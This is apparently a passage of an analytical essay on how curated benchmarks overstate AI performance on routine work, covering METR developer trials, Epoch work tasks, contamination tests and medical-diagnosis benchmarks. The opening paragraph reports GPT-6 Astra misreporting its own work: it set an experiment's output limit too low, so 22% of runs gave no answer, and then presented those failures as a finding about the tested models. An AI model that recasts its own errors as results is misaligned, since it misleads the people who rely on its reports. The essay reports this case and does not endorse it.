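Some mistakes were more serious than a missing requirement. GPT-6 Astra planned and ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. It had the information to notice its error, so the data and workflow don't explain the failure. However, a new employee who made the same mistake would probably have shown the results to a colleague before finishing, which the test did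 not allow.

In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that none of six models could do any of Epoch's work tasks to the employee standard without help. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. A month earlier, the leaders then, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had tied on the work tasks, although GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead on the index. With so few tasks, a single bad attempt can move an average by several points, so the tie may hide a real difference.

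Epoch's selection rule partly explains why no model passed a task. The researchers removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the task had stayed and Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it, the model's average over 12 equally weighted tasks would have been about 68%, only three points higher, but it would probably no longer be true that no model passed any task. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the remaining set will always make AI look unable to do the job.

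### Developers who wouldn't give up AI

METR (2026) reports that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer). METR, an evaluation group, had the developers list the tasks they meant to do on their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Benchmark results had suggested that AI would save programmers time, since models in early 2025 could already solve well over half of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

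The trial measured what happened when particular people used particular tools, so it doesn't show that the models couldn't do the tasks. A developer who knows a project well may fix a bug faster than they can explain it to an agent and check the result. Checking also seems to take real work, since maintainers judged that about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge.

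METR began a second trial in August 2025 with better tools. Ten developers from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and 47 new developers finished 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included no effect, ranging from 38% faster to 9% slower for the first group and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the second.

The second trial also had a selection problem. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Other developers refused to take part, and METR probably made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The selection formula applies here with the time AI saves in place of the chance of a correct answer. The tasks with the largest savings were least likely to enter the trial, so the covariance is negative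 and the measured saving is too low.

Even a few missing tasks can distort the measured time saving. If AI reduces the time needed by 4% on the tasks developers submit, but would reduce it by 50% on the one task in ten they hold back, the true saving is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 50%, or 8.6%, assuming all the tasks would take equally long without AI. METR says its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup and weak evidence of its size. Some developers also worked on something else while their agents ran, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

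Routine work is therefore not automatically an unselected sample. The first trial came closer to one, because fewer developers minded working without AI.

### Tasks that METR rated as messy

METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the current version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with written instructions and an automatic scoring function. The estimate relies on these tasks being a sample from some wider population, and it does not depend on how long the AI takes.

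To see how far such tasks differ from ordinary work, METR rated a set of them on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is new, whether resources are limited, and whether the environment changes while the agent works. A task gets one point for each factor that applies. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports an average score of only 3.2 out of 16. Among tasks that took people equally long, success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point.

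We can't safely extend that line to very messy tasks, because METR had few of them and a success rate can't fall below zero. The ratings show only a correlation between messiness and failure. Messy tasks may also be harder for people, in ways that completion time doesn't capture. But METR's review of failed attempts also suggests that messiness hurts agents' performance, because they struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information.

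In METR's tests, models improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. This suggests that performance on messy work lags behind performance on tidy work but is still improving, at least within the range of messiness tested.

A smaller experiment used recent changes from METR's own software projects, which the models couldn't have seen in training. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these changes as the maintainers did. The models did worse than we would expect from the maintainers' times, but about as well as we would expect from the contractors' times. Much of what looks like a lack of skill on company work may therefore be a lack of background knowledge, which a new employee would share.

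Outside software, the time a task takes a person is a poor predictor of whether a model can do it. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken a professional longer. Models still could not do some jobs that are quick for a person, such as transcribing music, but could finish in minutes some coding work that would take a person hours.

### Where curated scores held, and whether the gap is closing

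Curated scores overstated results most for freelance projects and office work, where the models' own work was often inadequate. The scores also led people to expect too much of AI programming tools in early 2025, though how developers used the tools may have mattered as much as the models did. In Thailand, the system's accuracy stayed fairly close to its score on photographs it could read, but the score excluded the many it couldn't. The mammography software kept its advantage in routine screening. The Nairobi result is harder to compare, because there was no benchmark-based prediction of how much a tool like AI Consult would reduce errors.

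The two medical imaging systems did the same narrow job in the test and in use. Freelancers and researchers, by contrast, have to work out what a good result would look like and then check whether they have produced it. Brand and Burnham (2026) make a related point about GDPval and the Remote Labor Index in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they say the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

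The gap between AI performance on selected tasks and on routine work is closing for office jobs, though nobody has measured how fast on a random sample of jobs. The best automation rate for freelance projects rose more than sixfold in under a year, and Epoch has begun to automate a task its staff used to do. Scores on the original GDPval are around 80% and can't rise much further, so any progress on freelance projects will narrow the gap between the two measures.

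Progress also seems to be spread across many kinds of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks. They found steady improvement across most of the tasks, with few sudden jumps. The study included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so it doesn't cover the drawing, animation and design work where freelancers still have their largest lead.

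## Measuring the gap and correcting for it

Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis for 80% of a journal's published cases but only 60% of a hospital's own patients. The editor's choice of cases could explain the gap, but the published cases may also have been in the model's training data, or the hospital's doctors may have marked its answers more strictly. To measure the effect of selection, we have to rule out these other causes.

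### Has the model seen the cases before?

A model can't have memorized a case that appeared after its training data ended, so researchers often compare its scores on older and newer cases. Brodeur and colleagues did this for o1-preview, whose training data ended in October 2023. The model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the conference cases published before the cutoff and 73.5% of those published after it. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.59).

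That is weak evidence against contamination, because few of the cases were new. The percentages and the total of 143 cases imply 87 correct out of 109 older cases and 25 out of 34 newer ones, which gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −10 to 23 percentage points. Contamination may have added anywhere from nothing to 20 points to the older scores.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, use the standard rule that the smallest effect a test will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 times its standard error. Here the standard error is 8.5 points, so the test could reliably detect only effects of about 24 points or more. Brodeur and colleagues would have needed about 700 cases on each side of the cutoff to detect the observed difference of 6.3 points. The journal published about 38 suitable cases a year, so 700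 new ones would take 18 years. Adding thousands of older cases would cut the wait only to about ten years.

Running the same cases many times doesn't solve this. Lopez and colleagues ran their 61 conference cases 20 times per model, which gave 1,220 answers but still only 61 cases. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) warns that researchers who count repeated answers or near-duplicate questions as independent will overestimate what their test can detect.

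Newer cases may also be harder or easier than older ones, and the interval accounts only for chance. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% on an earlier period and 72.8% on a later one, with an interval of −5 to 9 points for the difference. The paper acknowledges that the topics may have differed in difficulty, so that interval can't set a limit on the effect of contamination. Some benchmarks have no newer cases. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* used 67 case studies from books published between 2020 and 2023, before the training cutoff of every model tested.

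Another approach is to reword each question and see whether the score falls. A model that has the skill should do about as well on both versions, while one that memorized the original should do worse on the new wording. Xiao and Cheng checked this method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on leaked test questions. Those models scored about 19 points higher on the original wording than on the new one, after a correction for changes in difficulty. The correction matters because rewording one benchmark lowered scores by about 21 points even for models that had never seen it.

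The rankings of 47 public models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, were almost identical on original and reworded questions. Contamination may therefore distort models' scores more than their rankings. But rewording would probably work less well on case reports, because a model might match a patient with an unusual set of findings to a memorized case in any wording.

Researchers can also create a false contamination effect by choosing questions after seeing the results. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a model that, after training on leaked questions, correctly answered 25 that it had previously missed. Its accuracy on fresh versions of those 25 rose by 40 points. The same calculation for the 12 unleaked questions on which it had gone from wrong to right gave a rise of 25 points, so most of the apparent effect came from picking questions on which the model had improved.

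### The same marking for every case

Published and routine cases need to be scored by the same rule. Brodeur and colleagues, for example, used different rules for the main percentages they reported for conference cases and emergency patients.

The form of the question matters too. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems six cases as both multiple-choice and open questions. The patients and images were the same, but 16 of the 42 verdicts changed between pass and fail. The systems did better on the open question in ten of those 16 and on multiple choice in six. Each system answered each version only once, so some verdicts might have changed even if the question had stayed the same.

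The same graders should also mark all the answers. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared a medical AI product called Doctorina with eight doctors and four general models. One group of reviewers marked Doctorina and the doctors, and another group later marked the general models. The reviewers could see whose answers they were marking. Doctorina's first diagnosis was right in 82.0% of cases, and that of Kimi K3, one of the general models, was right in 78.7%. The whole difference could be due to chance or to slightly more lenient marking by the first group.

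A fairer procedure would mix the answers to published and routine cases, put them all in the same format, and have two graders mark each one without knowing which set it came from. Graders will recognize some famous cases anyway, so the researchers should also ask them to guess the source.

Marking published and hospital cases identically doesn't correct errors in the reference answers. If a model diagnoses 80% of a hospital's patients correctly, but the recorded diagnosis is wrong for one patient in ten, its measured score will be about 72%, assuming its errors are unrelated to those in the records. The score drops because the model is marked wrong when its diagnosis is right and the record is wrong. Diagnoses in published cases are usually better confirmed, so this alone could create a gap of up to eight points.

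### Separating the choice of cases from the editing

A benchmark of case reports uses an unusual selection of cases, each edited by someone who knows the answer, as Hirosawa and colleagues acknowledge. To separate the effects of selection and editing, researchers could test the same model on published and consecutive cases, giving it each case both as raw notes and as an edited summary. The scores here are invented.

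| | Raw notes | Edited summary |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive patients | 60% | 72% |
| Published cases | 45% | 65% |

Each comparison then has a different meaning.

| Comparison | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive patients, edited minus raw | Effect of editing on ordinary patients | +12 points |
| Published cases, edited minus raw | Effect of editing on the editor's chosen patients | +20 points |
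| Raw notes, published minus consecutive | Effect of the choice of cases, without editing | −15 points |
| Edited summaries, published minus consecutive | Effect of the choice of cases, with editing | −7 points |
| Published summaries minus consecutive raw notes | Both effects together | +5 points |

Most studies make only the last comparison. In this example, two large effects nearly cancel, so that comparison would make published cases look like a fairly good guide to performance in the hospital. With a better editor or a model that knows more rare diseases, the effects could stop cancelling. Editing also helps more with the published cases here, so subtracting the same amount from every score would not correct for it.

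Comparing edited and raw text from the same patients is a cleaner test than comparing published cases with consecutive ones, because the diseases and the correct answers stay the same. Contamination can also distort the second comparison, unless the published cases appeared after the model's training cutoff. The same-patient comparison leaves out patients whose illness nobody explained, because no one can write a summary of their case with the answer in mind. Researchers would have to test the model on those patients' raw notes and report the results separately.

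Zhu and colleagues nearly filled the top row of the first table when they gave models different accounts of the same emergency admissions. Their result also depended on the wording of the prompt. For one model, rewording it cut the advantage of the benchmark-style summary from 15 to 10 points, and that of the discharge history from 21 to 7. Researchers who fill in the table should therefore try more than one prompt.

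Raw notes for published cases are the hardest part to obtain, because they stay in hospital records and journals print only the write-up. But *MedCaseAgent* (2026) collected the hospital records of 30 patients whose doctors had published a case report or prepared one for submission. It used the records to test AI-written reports, and a similar collection could be used to test AI diagnosis.

However, thirty patients would be too few for that. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect of editing, researchers would need about 150 patients if the two texts led to different results for one patient in five. To have the same chance of detecting a ten-point effect of the choice of cases, they would need about 330 patients from each source, because they would be comparing different patients.

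### Sampling patients and counting exclusions

A hospital can avoid the selection problem by testing the model on a random sample of its own patients. Kawano and colleagues recommend a *probability sample*, in which every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The chances don't have to be equal, because the evaluator can weight each case by one divided by its chance of selection.

In our 1,000-patient example, a random sample of 145 would include only about seven people with rare diseases. The hospital could instead take all 50 patients with rare diseases and one in ten of everyone else, which also totals 145. If each sampled patient without a rare disease then counts ten times, the weighted average estimates accuracy over all 1,000 patients, and the hospital also learns much more about accuracy on rare diseases.

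A consecutive sample is easier to run and stops researchers from picking interesting patients, but two weeks of patients in winter will include too many influenza cases. Any sample from a single hospital also doesn't show how the model would perform elsewhere. Kawano and colleagues warn that, for AI tools already in use, the conversations people review are a poor sample because they are often those that drew a complaint or an automatic flag.

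If a benchmark isn't a random sample, its builders can publish how many cases they left out and why, so that readers can work out how much the exclusions could change a model's score. Bokov and colleagues used 300 of 310 conference cases. If a model got 80% of the 300 right, its score on all 310 would be between 77.4% and 80.6%. MedEVM kept 1.4% of its original case reports, so a model that got 80% of those right could score anywhere from about 1% to nearly 100% on the full set.

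The count covers only the 310 cases that the builders started with, which journal editors had already chosen. Extending the count to include the editors' selection would require the journal to record how many patients its editors considered and why they rejected the others.

### Weights can't fill an empty group

When a benchmark has too many rare diseases, the obvious correction is to give them less weight. In our example, the system gets 85% of the ordinary, well-documented cases right and 65% of the rare ones. The hospital has ten times as many of the first kind, so the reweighted score is

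(500 × 85% + 50 × 65%) / 550 = 83.2%

The original benchmark score was 70%, and the true figure for the hospital is 66%. Reweighting increased the error from 4 points to 17. The surplus of rare diseases had offset most of the error caused by the missing patients, and reweighting removed only the surplus.

Similarly, *Weight a Minute* (2025) reports that weighting a medical trial's results to match an unsuitable population can cause more bias than leaving them unweighted.

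The 83.2% is a good estimate for the 550 patients of the two kinds that the benchmark includes. The other 450, who had messy records or no diagnosis, had no chance of selection. We can only combine what we know about the first group with every possible result for the second:

- The system gets 457.5 of the 550 covered patients right on average, which contributes 45.75 points to its accuracy over all 1,000.
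- If it got all of the other 450 wrong, its accuracy would be 45.75%.
- If it got all of them right, its accuracy would be 45.75 + 45 = 90.75%.

The true figure of 66% lies within this range, but a hospital could hardly base a decision on a range this wide. Assuming the missing patients are no easier than the covered ones would lower the top of the range to 83.2%. This assumption seems reasonable for messy records, but the benchmark can't confirm it.

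A small amount of new data would help much more. Suppose the hospital draws 40 of the missing 450 patients at random, and experts judge the system's answers. The system's true accuracy on this group is 45%, so it would typically get about 18 right. The range for the whole hospital would shrink to roughly 59% to 73%, if we ignore the uncertainty in the other two groups. Like any test that includes patients without a confirmed diagnosis, this one would need experts who can give a verdict on them.

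*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) describes a way to bound a model's likely error without new test cases. An evaluator needs summary statistics for the target population and must know some of the characteristics that affect selection, such as age or income. The resulting bounds can be tighter than ours, which assume nothing about the missing patients. But the method requires every kind of patient to have some chance of entering the sample, and our 450 patients had no chance.

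Correcting for only one kind of selection can mislead even when no group is empty. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tested this with simulated outcomes for hospitals with a different mix of patients, where only some patients' outcomes were recorded. Methods that adjusted for only one of these problems gave wrong estimates when both were present. An evaluator who corrects a benchmark's mix of diseases but ignores undiagnosed patients makes a similar mistake.

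### Vignettes that stand for a population

Researchers can write new cases to match population data instead of adjusting an old benchmark. Seidel, Steiger and colleagues did this for Germany's medical on-call service in *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (2026). People contact the service by phone, online or in person about problems that seem urgent but not immediately life-threatening. They answer questions, and software recommends how soon they need care and where to get it.

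The researchers drew 50,000 assessments at random from the 3.2 million recorded in one year. They sorted these into 593 groups with similar answers and kept the 514 groups that either had at least 30 assessments or consisted entirely of emergencies. These covered 96.8% of the sample. They then produced one typical case for each group. In about a quarter of the groups this was a real assessment, unchanged, and in the rest an algorithm generated it. GPT-4.1 turned each case into a short text.

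Each case's weight is the size of its group. The typical group had 65 members, which corresponds to about 4,100 contacts a year. If a symptom checker gave dangerous advice on one of these cases, an evaluator could use the case's weight to estimate how many people might receive the same advice. The estimate assumes that the checker would treat everyone in the group alike, which the evaluator can't establish from one case.

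Using a single case for each group also distorts the population. If 58% of a group are women, its one typical patient will probably be a woman, who will also represent the men. After weighting, 71% of the cases were female, compared with 57% of the sample. The share of children aged 9 to 13 fell from 2.2% to 0.2%, and that of people who could wait more than 24 hours for care fell from 14.0% to 7.7%.

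Giving the male cases more weight wouldn't be a simple fix, because the weights reflect how common each set of complaints is. The imbalance between the sexes probably matters little for this triage software. When Seidel and colleagues switched the patient's sex in cases that weren't specific to one sex, the recommendation changed in only three. The result could differ for other software.

The cases are also more complete than the originals because the method favored detail. They contain answers to 19.4 questions on average, compared with 15.1 in a typical assessment. That should make them easier, although doctors initially found that some lacked important details and others contained contradictions. The cases also have no verified answers yet. The original recommendations came from the triage software, and five medical experts are due to judge every case before the researchers release the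 set.

Nkansah and colleagues used a simpler method to match their 150 cases to a population. They took 2024 patient counts for each diagnosis from Poland's National Health Fund and wrote more cases for the more common diagnoses. But they left out diagnoses reported for fewer than five patients and codes that describe only a symptom, so the cases could not represent someone who went home with "chest pain" as their recorded diagnosis.

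The Polish cases therefore reflect how often doctors make common diagnoses, not how often patients arrive with a problem that nobody can diagnose. The patients were also invented, and the AI model that played them had instructions to answer truthfully. Matching the diseases to a population does not remove the other advantages of a teachable case.

### Plans made before the results

Researchers can also select results after a study ends, by changing what they count as success or which run of a model they report. To guard against this, they can register the study before it starts by depositing a dated plan that sets out which patients they will include, how they will score the answers and which comparison matters most.

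Zhu and colleagues wrote down a rule for each main test before running it. They reported six tests that failed, most of them about whether simulated test results leak the diagnosis. The large effect of edited text turned up in a later, unplanned analysis. They then set a rule for repeating that analysis on other patients, requiring both differences to be statistically significant and at least 5 points, and the result passed. This makes the finding more convincing than if they had published only the successful analysis, although the patients came from the same hospital.

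The Polish study shows why a plan matters. Its protocol had two main measures: whether the first diagnosis was right, and whether the right diagnosis was among the top three. The researchers couldn't calculate the second from the reviewers' records, so they chose a new set of measures afterwards. They had also run Doctorina four times on the same cases. They dropped two runs that came from another version of the software and, of the other two, used the one with fewer technical failures for the main results.

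Nkansah and colleagues disclosed all this, so readers can check how much it matters. Doctorina led the doctors by 25.0 points in the main run and 23.7 in the other, so this result doesn't depend on which run is used. Its 8-point lead over Claude Opus 5 is less secure because it fell to 6.7 points in the other run, with an interval that included zero.

A registered plan can still specify the wrong patients. The clinic trial of AMIE followed patients forward in time, but its participants accounted for only about 7% of the clinic's urgent appointments. Such studies are also slow. Even the emergency study, which used existing records and didn't have to wait for patients to arrive, appeared in a journal in April 2026, 16 months after OpenAI released o1. By then, OpenAI had released stronger models.

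### Hard cases kept separate

A random sample is a poor way to study rare mistakes, because it contains few chances to make them. For *ClinEdge*, Sharma and colleagues chose 32 real cases, mostly in orthopedics, because each had a feature they expected to mislead an AI system. One X-ray, for example, shows a second fracture that is easy to miss.

The seven systems passed 47 of 224 attempts, or 21%. The researchers say the failure rates "should never be read as everyday error rates". If one ordinary case in 100 had such a feature, a failure rate of 79% on those cases would add about 0.8 errors per 100 patients. If one in ten did, it would add about eight. Nobody has measured how common these features are, so we can't tell from the benchmark which figure is closer to the truth.

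The 32 cases are more useful for studying how systems fail. All seven systems failed the same 11 cases, and on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice questions most systems chose the same wrong answer. A doctor who asks a second AI system to check the first may therefore get the same mistake again. A random sample of a few hundred patients might not have revealed these shared errors.

The benchmark can't show whether doctors would do better, because no doctors took the test. Sharma and colleagues withhold 28 of the 32 cases to limit contamination, so outsiders can't check most of the material without the team's help.

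### Why evaluators will keep using curated cases

Marking answers for a random sample of patients takes a lot of work. For the emergency study, two doctors had to review 79 full records and score more than 900 lists of diagnoses. A published case comes with its answer, so an evaluator can test a new model on it within hours of the model's release.

Privacy rules limit which models researchers can test on real charts. The data agreement for the Boston hospital records led Zhu and colleagues to run every model on their own server, so they couldn't include proprietary ones. Much of the evidence about raw charts therefore comes from weaker models, while anyone can give a published case to the newest models. Brodeur and colleagues did test o1 on real records, through a private connection. The German cases may help, because they come from routine data and the researchers plan to make them public.

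Curated cases also have more reliable answers. If a pathologist has confirmed the disease, an evaluator can be fairly sure that a different diagnosis is wrong. Such cases are therefore useful for testing whether a model can recognize a rare disease when the evidence is there. They are also useful for checking whether a new version of a model has lost an ability, since both versions are tested on the same cases and marked the same way.

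A test set of instructive published cases can better support claims about everyday cases if its builders add a second score. Zhu and colleagues recommend also testing each model on only the information recorded when the patient arrived, and reporting that result next to the main one.
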